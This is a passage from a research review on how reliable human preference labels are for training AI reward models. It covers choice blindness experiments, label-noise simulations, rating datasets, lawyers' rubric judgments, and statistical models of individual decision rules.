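*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that people notice swaps they don't report. In its first experiment, 41 people chose between pairs of photographs and then explained their choices aloud. Eight times per person, the researchers swapped the chosen photograph for the rejected one. Participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time. After the researchers revealed the trick, participants picked out 84% of the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all the pairs, including more than 80% of those they hadn't reported, with few false alarms. Their pupils had widened when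 the wrong photograph appeared, even in trials where they didn't object. Ten people never objected during the experiment, and nine of them said afterwards that they had thought the wrong photographs were part of the experiment.

The same gap appears in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, where adolescents reported about 10% of changes at the time and more than half afterwards. Wu's data also show signs of it, since nine participants who hadn't objected to any swap described the swapping in a questionnaire at the end. But photographs are easier to recognise than two unfamiliar paragraphs on the same subject, and Grassi and colleagues showed each photograph for five seconds before asking for an explanation. The rate of unreported noticing may therefore be much higher in their study than among annotators.

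Forgetting doesn't seem to be the whole explanation either. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) asked 88 people to rate how sympathetic 20 faces looked on a scale from 1 to 10, then secretly changed three of each person's ratings by three points. Participants noticed 41% of the changes. When later asked for their original ratings, they recalled them exactly for 43% of the changes they had missed and 52% of those they had noticed, a difference that could be due to chance. They gave the altered number in about 3% of cases.

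Sagana and colleagues acknowledge that participants might have judged the faces afresh instead of remembering their ratings. This hardly matters for whether a preference existed, because giving a similar rating twice suggests a stable opinion either way. However, later ratings did drift slightly in the direction of the alteration.

A more direct test is to show people the same pair twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of comparisons. If each person had a fixed preference and made random errors, the error rate per choice would have to be 20%, compared with about 5% for the median participant in Birnbaum's gambling experiment. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some mismatches may be ties.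 Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that preferences between responses are real and often weak.

The 91% of swaps that participants missed wouldn't be an error rate for training data, even if all of them came from people with no preference. Participants made their choices before the swap, and an ordinary annotation platform would have recorded those choices correctly. Wu argues that it makes no practical difference whether participants noticed a swap without reporting it, because a developer receives the same corrupted label either way. That would be true if something in the pipeline altered labels and relied on annotators to catch the changes, but normally nothing does. The experiment shows that asking annotators to confirm or justify a recorded choice is a poor way to check it.

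### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu separately tested how much unreliable choices would harm a reward model by randomly flipping the labels of 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training comparisons in the Anthropic dataset. Wu then trained two kinds of reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss: DeBERTa, with 86 million parameters, and Gemma-2-2B, with about 2 billion. The test set kept its original labels.

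The main measure was the reward margin, the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. Wu estimated that the margin halved when 16.3% of labels were wrong for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen response scored higher, changed much less. For DeBERTa, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20%, and 4.5 points with 30%. With half the labels flipped, it fell by 17.4 points, to the level of guessing.

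The arithmetic of the Bradley-Terry model explains most of this contrast. Suppose annotators pick A over B 73% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 1. If 30% of the labels are then flipped at random, A wins 0.7 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0.27, or 59%, and the gap shrinks to 0.37. A still ranks correctly above B. Flipping just under a quarter of the labels would halve the gap for this pair, and flipping 19% would halve it for a pair with a 90% win rate. A correctly fitted model should therefore produce smaller gaps when choices become less reliable. Like the earlier distortions of the gaps, this shrinkage matters mainly for training with a drift penalty.

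Accuracy also changed more than Wu's "virtually unchanged" suggests. A fall of 4.5 points is about a quarter of the way down to chance. With 30% of the labels flipped, the DeBERTa models ranked about 20% of the test pairs differently from the models trained on the original labels. Many of these changes cancelled out in the accuracy figure because some pairs went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

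As the labels got worse, the correlation between a response's length and its score also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.22 with 10% flipped and 0.29 with 30% flipped. With 50% flipped, it was 0.15, but the rank correlation was 0.39. Wu compares the 0.39 with the original 0.16, which overstates the increase because only the 0.39 is a rank correlation. The 50% result is still odd, since random labels contain no information about whether length is good. The association may come from how the networks represented long texts before this training began.

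Wu also flipped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, which nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while flipping the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. Wu argues that choice blindness is most likely on close pairs, but the evidence for this comes from separate tests on language models acting as judges, not from the human participants. The simulation is also harsher than real indecision because it reversed the label on every close pair, whereas an annotator with no clear preference would pick each response about half the time.

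To see whether the damage reached the final output, Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and had each reward model pick the best of the first N, with N doubling from 1 to 64 (best-of-N selection). A reward model trained on the original labels then scored the picks. Its own picks improved by 0.335 points as N grew, but the improvement shrank to about zero for the model trained with 50% of labels flipped, as one would expect from random labels. Because the original model scored its own picks, the comparison favours it and doesn't show how much worse people would find the other models' picks.

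Every reward model gave higher scores to the responses it selected as N increased, including the one trained on random labels. Wu calls this an illusion of optimization. It would happen with any scoring rule, because the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first 32. A developer who tracks only the reward model's scores would therefore see apparent progress even if the responses had not improved.

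When an annotator switches between judging by accuracy and judging by brevity, the resulting errors depend on the responses. Unlike random flips, which only shrink every gap, these errors can change the ranking, as the unequal comparison counts did for the annotator with two rules.

### Nobody has matched annotators to decision rules

None of these researchers assigned annotators to named strategies such as tallying or take-the-best. The PreferRead annotators came closest to describing their decisions when they picked a reason, but different strategies can lead to the same reason. Someone who ticks "more accurate" may have compared only accuracy, or may have weighed five criteria and found that accuracy made the difference. As of late 2026, no published study appears to identify annotators' strategies by asking them to think aloud.

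In the closest work, *Analyzing Human Heuristics and Strategies in Everyday Decision-Making Conversations* (2026) classifies 3,416 uses of heuristics by people discussing everyday decisions, such as what to eat. People most often went by feeling (46%) or by what came easily to mind (27.5%). Eliminating options by an attribute made up only 1.6% of uses, but it led to a decision at the highest rate. These categories are broader than most of the rules in the laboratory experiments, and people talking with someone else may offer arguments they wouldn't use alone.

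Wu's participants sometimes justified a choice with details from a response they had rejected, so explanations given afterwards are unreliable. Having annotators think aloud while reading might avoid some of this, but it could also change how they decide. A stronger design would record what annotators read, check whether they recognised any errors, and use pairs in which different decision rules favour different answers. For example, one answer could be complete and concise but contain one factual error, while the other is longer and less complete but has none. An annotator who reads the error, recognises it and still picks the first answer isn't putting accuracy first. Without the reading record and the check, the same choice could mean that they missed the error.

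## Interviews, surveys and rating records

People's explanations of how they made a choice are unreliable, but they show which rules people recognise as their own. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) collected such explanations for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* by interviewing 20 people in the United States about who should receive a donated kidney. Large rating datasets, by contrast, contain thousands of judgments of AI responses but few explanations, so researchers have to infer from the ratings what people rewarded.

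### Rules for allocating kidneys

The researchers recruited members of the public online in 2024. The interviewer asked them to imagine helping a hospital committee write its rules for kidney allocation, and to say which facts about a patient should count. They then made three choices, each between two patients, and explained their reasons. Each comparison listed the same six facts: the years of life a transplant would probably add, number of dependents, obesity, working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list, and serious crimes.

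In the first comparison, the participant had to weigh two facts they had called relevant against each other. The other two comparisons were the same for everyone, and the researchers picked them because many people in an earlier study had changed their answers to them. The 20 participants also split on these, with 14 choosing the same patient in one and 12 in the other.

Several people described rules that psychologists would recognise. One put years of life first and considered dependents only if the years were close, which is a lexicographic semiorder. Another gave one patient three points and the other two, which is tallying, but added that dependents and years of life should count for more. In difficult comparisons, eight people based their decision on a single feature and four gave the patients points.

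Half of the participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules. Three considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many, and one of them explained that losing a parent causes enormous suffering whether one child is affected or two. Some counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the interviewer had told them that people on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Some features mattered only in certain cases; for example, two participants counted dependents only if the dependents, or the patient, were young.

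A single score can represent most of these rules, including conditions such as counting dependents only if the patient is young. The exceptions depend on comparing the two patients. Seven participants ignored small differences, and another gave waiting time more weight when the patients were otherwise similar. Keswani and colleagues conclude that linear models are hard to justify for such decisions. They accept that a neural network might predict the choices, but object that people couldn't check whether it reasons as they do.

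Some participants may also have used more than one rule. The participant who counted points in one comparison fell back on the most important feature in the next, though this could be a single, longer rule in which the most important feature breaks ties. While explaining their reasons, four people changed their minds about whether a feature mattered. One first said that working hours shouldn't count, then used them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. The interview may have caused some of these changes by making people think harder.

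After the three comparisons, participants rated how well five descriptions matched their own way of deciding. Many chose the description of assigning weights to features and adding them up, although eight people had settled difficult cases on the basis of a single feature. They could say which features mattered more but couldn't give precise weights. Many also confused how they had decided with how they thought a hospital should decide. Keswani and colleagues found the reasons people gave for particular choices more informative than these general descriptions.

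Like the gambles, the kidney decisions are much more structured than comparisons of chatbot answers, because everyone saw the same six facts, already sorted and measured. Three choices per person are also too few to test whether the rules people described predict what they choose. That test requires models fitted to many more kidney choices by the same person.

### What people said they valued and what they rewarded

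Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared people's stated priorities with their ratings of AI responses, using PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Participants first rated how important various qualities were to them on sliders from 0 to 100. The paper analysed seven of these qualities: factuality, helpfulness, fluency, safety, creativity, including several viewpoints, and reflecting the user's values. Helpfulness and factuality had the highest average ratings, at about 89, and reflecting the user's values had the lowest, at 54.

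Participants then had a median of six conversations each. At the start of a conversation, up to four models answered the same prompt, and the participant rated each answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 1,396 participants and 29,347 responses from 21 models.

Simply comparing the ratings of long and short answers would be misleading, because some prompts call for longer answers and some people give higher ratings. Chen and colleagues therefore used a regression that compares only answers to the same prompt by the same participant:

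s = α + β_1 x_1 + … + β_12 x_12 + μ + π + ε

Here s is the rating, and α is a constant for the conversation that accounts for everything its answers share, such as the topic and the participant's generosity. Each x is how far the answer is above or below the conversation's average on one feature of the text, and β is that feature's weight. The terms μ and π account for which model wrote the answer and where it appeared on the screen, and ε is the remaining error. If one participant rates a short answer 50 and a long one 60, and another rates them 80 and 90, both give the same evidence about length, a 10-point difference.

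Seven of the 12 features were meant to match the qualities in the survey. For factuality, for example, the researchers counted numbers and capitalised words. The survey hadn't asked about the other five, which included length, formatting and refusal phrases. Some of the weights were:

| Feature | Rating points per standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 |
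| Refusal or disclaimer phrases | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence | +1.58 |
| Caution phrases | +0.05 |

Length had the largest weight, but it explained only a small part of the ratings. The gap between a participant's highest and lowest rating in a conversation was typically 52 points. The model that wrote an answer and the answer's position explained 19.5% of the variation within conversations, and adding all 12 features raised this to 25.6%. The remaining variation could come from content the features don't measure, noise, or people changing how they judge. The weight on length also doesn't prove that people like length for its own sake, since longer answers may contain more useful information.

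The weights people applied changed with the question, and a reward model can learn such changes. The weight on length rose by 1.38 points for each standard deviation increase in prompt length, and by 1.68 points in conversations about controversial topics. In those conversations, people also penalised refusal phrases less and gave less weight to relevance.

### Priorities, perceptions and requests

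If people act on their stated priorities, someone who cares more about factuality than about other qualities should give more weight to the factuality feature. Chen and colleagues found almost no sign of this. Across the seven qualities, a priority one standard deviation higher was associated with an average of 0.09 points more weight on the matching text feature (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.25).

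That could mean people don't know what they value, but the text features were also poor measures. After each conversation, participants rated their chosen answer on the same seven qualities. Their ratings of factuality were almost unrelated to the answer's numbers and capitalised words, and more closely related to its length. Someone could want factual answers and favour the ones that seemed factual, yet their preferences could still show no link with the researchers' measure.

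Chen and colleagues therefore tried a measure based on perceptions. For each of the 21 models, they averaged other participants' ratings of its chosen answers on each quality. The link with stated priorities was clearer with this measure, at 0.93 points. When they matched each priority with a different quality, the link disappeared, with an average of −0.06. So people who said they cared about creativity tended to give higher ratings to models that others found creative. But part of the improvement may come from averaging many people's opinions, which removes noise that remains in a feature of a single answer.

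Participants' written comments were more informative about length. Using coding rules that detected only about a fifth of requests about length, the researchers found that 24% of participants asked for longer answers and 7% for shorter ones. People who asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight. The estimated drop would be 6.16 points for someone who did so in all their other conversations, enough to cancel the average preference for longer answers. The drop was 3.50 points when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations. Developers might therefore learn more by asking users directly about length than by using a helpfulness slider.

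Participants also rated how much each quality had influenced their choice. These influence ratings were closely related to their ratings of the chosen answer on the same quality, but only weakly related to the text features. However, participants gave both sets of ratings together, after choosing an answer. As with the justifications in Wu's swapping experiment, the influence ratings may be after-the-fact explanations of the choice.

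### Differences between people and within one person

People differed in how much they rewarded length. The average weight on length was 0.23 standard deviations of a person's own ratings, and the weights had a standard deviation of 0.17 across people. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer shorter answers when everything else is equal.

Six conversations per person weren't enough to identify those people. Chen and colleagues split each participant's conversations into two random halves and estimated the weights separately in each. The correlation between the two estimates, averaged over the features, was only 0.02. In simulations with this little data, real differences of the estimated size produced correlations almost as low.

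For most features, the weights varied at least as much between one person's conversations as between people. Switching between strategies would produce this pattern, but so would a fixed strategy in which length matters only for some requests. The regression can't distinguish the two.

Adding information about each person barely improved predictions. A linear model that ignored individual differences correctly predicted which of two answers a participant would rate higher in 65.8% of pairs. The most useful personal information, such as comments from the participant's other conversations, raised this by 0.13 percentage points. Stated priorities gave no detectable improvement, and demographic information reduced accuracy by 0.55 points.

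A stronger model with no personal information gained 1.11 points. About 0.35 points came from training on comparisons instead of ratings, and the other 0.76 from letting features combine more flexibly. This second gain suggests that people's judgments don't follow a simple weighted sum of these features. It is weaker evidence against a single score, because a model trained on pairs of answers may have learned thresholds and interactions, which a single score can include, or ways of comparing two answers that a single score can't represent.

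### Why weights don't reveal the rule

A linear regression gives each feature a fixed number of points, but people don't have to judge this way for the weights to look sensible. Suppose four people rate answers that are accurate, complete, both or neither, and each combination is equally common:

| How the person rates | Neither | Accurate only | Complete only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 10 points for each quality | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
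| Gives 20 points only if the answer has both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Gives 20 points if the answer has either | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Picks a quality at random and gives 20 points if the answer has it | 0 | 0 or 20 | 0 or 20 | 20 |

The regression gives accuracy and completeness a weight of 10 each for all four people, because a weight is an average effect. For the person who requires both qualities, accuracy adds 20 points to a complete answer and nothing to an incomplete one, which averages to 10. The weights correctly show that both qualities matter to everyone, but they don't show which rule each person uses.

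A researcher could learn more from the average rating for each combination. The averages would identify the person who requires both qualities and the one who is satisfied with either. They wouldn't distinguish the person who adds from the person who switches, because both give an accurate but incomplete answer 10 points on average. For that, the researcher would need the individual ratings. The person who adds always gives this answer 10, while the person who switches gives it 0 half the time and 20 the other half. In real ratings, noise and unmeasured qualities would make this difference harder to see.

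When criteria overlap, their weights can also be a misleading guide to what people value. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) scored answers to open-ended questions on nine qualities and used the scores to predict which of two answers people preferred. Coherence had a weight of 0.59, completeness 0.41 and relevance −0.31. Taken literally, the negative weight means people prefer less relevant answers. Jahan and colleagues suggest that wordy answers scored well on relevance but lost the comparison. Or relevance may overlap with coherence and completeness, so that the negative weight corrects for counting the same merit more than once.

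Their linear model predicted 68% of the choices, about as many as GPT-4o did when judging the same answers. It is therefore a useful summary of the choices, but, as with the linear models of expert judges, it doesn't show that people add up the nine qualities.

### Errors that people miss

A low weight on accuracy can mean that people don't care about errors or that they don't notice them. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tried to separate these explanations. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of 900 outputs from language models of the time, and another marked whether each output contained any of ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request reduced the rating most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request also reduced it, but by much less.

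Hosking and colleagues then had models write answers in an authoritative or a cautious tone, and carefully checked 300 examples themselves for each kind of error. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the assertive answers. People also gave higher overall ratings to answers they found more assertive (correlation 0.68), though the researchers couldn't tell whether assertiveness made answers seem better or good answers seemed more assertive. Other researchers have found a preference for sycophantic answers, meaning answers that agree with the user.

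Missed errors can make an annotator who strictly puts accuracy first look like one who trades it for style.

In another test, Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers answers that belonged to a different prompt. The crowdworkers rightly marked these as less relevant, but also as less factual, even though the prompt doesn't affect whether a statement is true. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall impression first and let it influence their judgment of each criterion. Weighted adding assumes instead that people judge the criteria first and then combine those judgments.

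### Lawyers with and without a rubric

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether judging documents on separate criteria gives the same result as comparing them as wholes. They recruited 51 lawyers, with a median of 10 years' experience, and used 30 legal tasks, such as summarising a credit agreement. For each task, a language model wrote documents at three levels of quality, following instructions to make them excellent, good or intermediate in depth, precision and four other respects.

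On some tasks, a lawyer compared three documents in pairs. On others, the lawyer scored each document using a rubric that legal experts had written, which added points for each item and deducted points for faults. The rubric therefore required a kind of weighted adding, while the comparisons let lawyers decide in their own way.

When comparing two documents, lawyers chose the one with the higher intended quality 66.9% of the time. That document had the higher rubric total only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Comparing two documents took a median of 1.9 minutes, against 4.7 for scoring one document with the rubric.

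The comparisons look less impressive once length is taken into account. The document with the higher intended quality was longer in 99.3% of pairs. In 300 pairs, the researchers replaced the weaker document with a new version longer than the excellent one. When twelve of the lawyers judged these pairs again, the excellent document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

Yang and colleagues estimated the role of length by assuming that being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it. Under that assumption, half the fall, or 13.3 percentage points, is associated with length. The excellent document originally won 20.3 points more often than chance, which leaves 7.0 points for everything else. Some of the 13.3 points could reflect quality, because a longer legal analysis may cover more, and the new versions may have been better in other ways.

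The size of the length gap hardly mattered. Lawyers chose the higher-quality document 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps (up to 337 words) and 65.7% of the time in the quarter with the largest (962 to 3,171 words). If lawyers had given credit for each extra page, larger gaps should have had a larger effect. The pattern fits a shortcut in which lawyers note only which document is longer, as in tallying, but it also fits a preference for detail that fades once a document becomes too long.

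The rubrics may not have covered the differences that mattered, so their poor result doesn't show that lawyers avoid weighing criteria. Yang and colleagues found that documents of different quality received the same points about three quarters of the time on individual rubric items that awarded points.

### Cycles in one person's judgments

Each lawyer who compared documents judged all three pairs in a set of three, so these data could contain cycles. There are 510 such sets, and lawyers choosing at random would produce a cycle in about a quarter of them. The dataset is public, so researchers could count the cycles. As of late 2026, no published study appears to report how often one person's judgments of AI responses form cycles.

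Some published rates of transitivity violations describe language models acting as judges, so they don't supply the missing figure for people. Jahan and colleagues report rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These are easy to mistake for human rates because the dataset contains 1.3 million human preferences.

Almost all of those human preferences come from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. A comment counts as preferred to an earlier one if it has a higher vote total, and ranking comments by a single number can't reveal a cycle. The dataset also combines many people's votes, so it doesn't record one person's judgments of all three comments.

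*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) also studies model judges. Depending on the model, between 33% and 50% of the documents had at least one cycle in the judge's preferences among the summaries. The nearest human evidence is in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), which applied the same consistency measures to human annotators and model judges and warns against treating human annotation as an absolute gold standard.

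*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposed checking annotators by counting cycles in their preferences, which would take little effort because nobody has to answer the same question twice. In the paper's example, an annotator's preferences among three sentences aren't transitive because the annotator judges the sentences by different criteria. A cycle can therefore be a sign that an annotator switched criteria, but a single mistake can also produce one.

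### Inconsistent ratings

Rating similar items very differently is another sign of unstable judgment. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues looked for this in *Position* (2026), using PRISM and PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They used a language model to find pairs of items that had similar meanings and had been rated by the same person. They called a pair inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points, as they did for 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms.

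The 20% inconsistency rate for all PRISM pairs together is probably a better guide than the median annotator's rate of 56%, because an annotator with only one or two similar pairs can easily reach 50% or 100%.

Some PRISM participants rated the same answer to the same prompt more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues examined the 44 cases in which the ratings differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, meaning that the person had no real opinion. For example, one person rated the same short greeting 10, 50 and 100. They classified another 14 as constructed preferences, meaning that the person could reasonably have judged the answer in more than one way. For example, someone gave ratings of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

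That example resembles switching between criteria, but the researchers inferred the reasons from the content and didn't ask the participant. A simpler explanation for some of the PRISM cases is that participants rated up to four answers side by side, so the same greeting could seem excellent next to three poor answers and poor next to three better ones. Chen and colleagues' regression avoids this problem by comparing only answers from the same conversation.

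The PluriHarms ratings don't have this weakness, but they measure how harmful prompts are, not how good answers are. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

Ghafouri and colleagues then tested the effect of removing the least consistent PluriHarms annotators, as a developer might. The majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, partly because the less consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. Random errors that cancel out wouldn't produce such a difference.

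The new verdicts aren't necessarily better. Someone who rates almost every prompt near 100 will look very consistent without thinking about any of them, which may explain part of the link between consistency and harsher ratings. Removing annotators at random would also change some close verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model. Filtering by consistency would remove careless annotators, but could also remove people who switch between two sensible ways of judging the same answer.

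## Models of one person's decision rule, tested on that person's choices

The kidney interviews did not show whether the rules people described would predict their choices. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2026) had hundreds of kidney choices from each person. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, they built a model that can learn such rules from the choices alone and compared its predictions with those of a plain weighted sum.

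### Editing the features, then combining them

The model has two stages. In the first, the person edits each feature by replacing the raw fact with what it is worth to them. Someone who cares only whether a patient has dependents gives one, two and three dependents the same value. Someone who ignores criminal records gives every record a value of zero. In the second stage, the person combines the two patients' edited features to choose between the patients. Cousins and colleagues' framework allows several ways of combining features, but the models they fitted all add up each patient's edited values and compare the totals.

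An editing rule can also depend on another feature of the same patient. For example, a person might count years of life only for patients without dependents.

To see whether the model could recover known rules, Cousins and colleagues simulated five decision-makers based on the interviews. One, DM1, gives a point to the patient who would gain more years of life, a point to each patient with dependents, and a point to each who has waited more than six years. Suppose patient A has two dependents, would gain 10 years of life and has waited 3 years, while patient B has no dependents, would gain 15 years and has waited 7. A gets one point and B gets two. DM1 then adds normally distributed noise, with a standard deviation of 1, to the difference in points, so it picks B 84% of the time. If B had waited only five years, the patients would tie and DM1 would pick each half the time.

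The points for dependents and waiting time are editing rules because each depends on only one patient, whereas the point for years of life depends on both. If two patients are otherwise alike, DM1 picks the one with more years 84% of the time, however large the difference. As with the accuracy-first annotator who errs one time in ten, no set of totals can produce the same rate for every pair among three such patients with different years, so the two-stage model can only approximate DM1.

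### What the axioms imply

Cousins and colleagues derive the model from axioms about how often a person picks one option over another. *Complementarity* means that the order of the options makes no difference, so someone who picks A over B 70% of the time picks B over A 30% of the time. Under *weak transitivity*, the rates for A against B and for B against C determine the rate for A against C, through one continuous function that applies to all options. *Codomain span* requires that, for any option and any rate strictly between 0 and 1, there is another option such that the person picks the first over the second at exactly that rate.

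Together, these three conditions imply that every option has a single score:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(h(A) − h(B))

The score is h, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. In the Bradley-Terry model, σ is the logistic curve. Weak transitivity alone doesn't assume a single underlying utility, as Cousins and colleagues stress, but together with the other two conditions in their theorem, it implies one.

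A further axiom, *noninteractive compositionality*, says that features work separately. If a researcher knows how changing the number of dependents affects the choice, and how changing the waiting time affects it, those two facts determine the effect of changing both. The score is then a sum of edited features:

h(A) = h_1(a_1) + h_2(a_2) + … + h_d(a_d)

In this formula, a_i is A's value on feature i, h_i is the editing rule for that feature, and d is the number of features. A weaker version of the axiom lets each editing rule depend on a few context features. If every editing rule is a straight line and σ is the logistic curve, the model becomes ordinary logistic regression, which assumes weighted adding.

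The model is therefore an alternative to linear scores, but it still combines its thresholds, diminishing returns and exceptions into one number per patient. Like every model of this form, it can't reproduce the choice rates of the two-rule annotator described in the theory section.

Cousins and colleagues also prove that if the options are countable, complementarity alone is enough to write the choice rate as a function of the difference between two numbers. The proof uses the numbers as labels, so the function can reproduce even a cycle. Suppose A, B and C get the numbers 2, 4 and 8. The differences A − B = −2, B − C = −4 and C − A = 6 each identify one pair, so a function can pick the first option in all three cases. But a higher number then no longer means a better option, so a developer couldn't train a language model to raise it.

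The axioms also describe an ideal more than they describe people. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that real choices sometimes violate both transitivity and complementarity. Codomain span can't hold exactly in one of their two studies, which had only 81 possible patients, too few to supply a rival for every possible choice rate. The fitted models use a single score whether or not the axioms hold.

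### How well the model predicts choices

The real choices came from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), in which participants judged 60 pairs of patients a day for 10 days. Study One had 15 participants and four features: dependents, decades of life gained, alcoholic drinks per day and crimes. Study Two had 40 participants and five features, including obesity and working hours. After removing repeated pairs and sessions with failed attention checks, Cousins and colleagues had an average of about 383 choices per person in the first study and 330 in the second. Each simulated decision-maker made 1,000 choices.

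They fitted a separate model to each person, training it on a random 70% of that person's choices and testing it on the rest, and repeated this 20 times. The table shows the average share of test choices that each kind of model predicted correctly.

| Model | Study One | Study Two | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Small neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
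| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| Bradley-Terry with a neural score | 90% | 78% | 77% |

The two-stage model predicted real people's choices no more accurately than logistic regression in Study One and one percentage point more accurately in Study Two, which is about one more correct prediction per person among roughly 100 test choices. The gain was four points for simulated decision-makers, which the researchers had programmed to use thresholds and similar rules.

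Real people may mostly do something close to weighted adding, but the studies of them were also poorly suited to detecting other rules. In Study One, every feature had only three levels, such as zero, one or two dependents. If more of a feature always counts in the same direction, a curved editing rule can differ from a straight line only in the value it gives the middle level. The earlier work on policy capturing also found that a linear model can predict people's judgments well even when they don't use a linear rule.

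The poor results in the last row probably reflect how hard it is to fit a more flexible score to a few hundred choices. They aren't evidence against the Bradley-Terry formula, because logistic regression on the differences between patients is a Bradley-Terry model with a linear score, and the version of the two-stage model in the first row uses the same formula.

The two-stage model beat both logistic regression and the small neural network on four of the five simulated decision-makers. The exception was DM5, which counts the features that favour each patient. This tallying rule, which can produce cycles, depends on comparing the patients, as does DM1's point for years of life. The test suggests that the model handles thresholds better than comparisons.

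### Participant P4

The model is also meant to show how a person decides. In the model of P4, a Study One participant, dependents and drinking mattered most and crimes hardly mattered. The first dependent made much more difference than the second. Years of life mattered only for patients with no dependents.

Logistic regression identified which features mattered but not the threshold or the exception. A decision tree captured both but did not show that crimes were irrelevant. The two-stage model predicted 78% of P4's test choices, compared with 76% for logistic regression and 70% for the tree. Its two-point lead over logistic regression is smaller than the standard deviation across random splits of the data, which was four to five points.

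The rule fitted to P4 is plausible and resembles what people said in the interviews, but nobody asked P4 whether it was right. Cousins and colleagues say the model's interpretations still need testing with users. For DM1, they could check the fitted rules against the program that defines it, and the model recovered the thresholds for dependents and waiting time. It correctly predicted 76% of DM1's choices, compared with 74% for logistic regression. Even a perfect model of DM1 would mispredict many choices, because DM1 chooses at random whenever the points are tied.

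A change in the fitted rule is also weak evidence that a person has changed their rule. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* notes that the best-fitting model for a session may not be the one the person used, and that different models can make the same predictions. As a baseline, the researchers simulated someone who always applied the same lexicographic rule, then measured how well models trained on different parts of that person's choices agreed. Any disagreement between these models comes from the fitting, so a real participant's models must disagree more than these do to suggest a change.

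### Different rules for different people

Cousins and colleagues assume that each person has one rule. Researchers in transport and marketing have tried models with several rules, called latent-class models because nobody observes which rule, or class, produced a choice. Hess, Stathopoulos and Daly (2011), in *Allowing for heterogeneous decision rules in discrete choice models*, give the probability of all of person n's choices as

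P_n = Σ_m π_m Π_t P(choice t | rule m)

The product multiplies the probabilities of the person's choices under rule m. The sum averages over the rules, weighting each by π_m, the share of people who use it. Fitting the model means finding the shares and the settings within each rule, such as its weights, that make the observed choices most likely.

Each person keeps the same rule throughout in this formula. If people instead pick a rule afresh for every choice, the sum goes inside the product:

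P_n = Π_t Σ_m π_m P(choice t | rule m)

The 60–40 split between accuracy and tallying in the earlier example could arise because annotators use different rules or because each annotator switches between the two. Several choices from each annotator can help distinguish these cases. If 60% of annotators always use accuracy and the rest always use tallying, 60% would follow accuracy on all eight pairs in a set where the rules disagree. If every annotator instead has a 60% chance of using accuracy on each pair, independently of the others, we would expect only 0.6^8, or 1.7%, to do so.

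Hess and colleagues applied the first formula to a Danish survey of 1,676 drivers. Each driver made eight choices between two car trips that differed only in time and cost. About 13.7% always chose the cheaper trip and 6.0% always chose the faster one. These drivers might have been following a lexicographic rule, or they might have been weighing time against money but with such a strong preference for one that none of the offers changed their choice.

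The researchers fitted four models. In two of them, everyone who trades time against money does so at the same rate, and in the other two the rate varies between people. One model of each kind also includes a class of people who always pick the cheaper trip and a class who always pick the faster one. The table gives each model's log-likelihood, where a higher (less negative) number means a better fit, and its estimate of the value of an hour's travel time in Danish kroner.

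| Model | Log-likelihood | Average value of an hour | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tastes | −8,926 | 41 | 0 |
| Same tastes, plus two one-criterion rules | −8,030 | 45 | 0 |
| Varied tastes | −7,361 | 89 | 268 |
| Varied tastes, plus two one-criterion rules | −7,350 | 71 | 126 |

Adding the rules improved the fit by 896 points when tastes were held equal, but by only 10 points when tastes could vary, which is still statistically significant. Letting tastes vary improved the fit by far more than 896 points. It also cut the estimated share of rule-followers from about 19% to under 10%, because the model could now explain roughly half of them as people with strong tastes.

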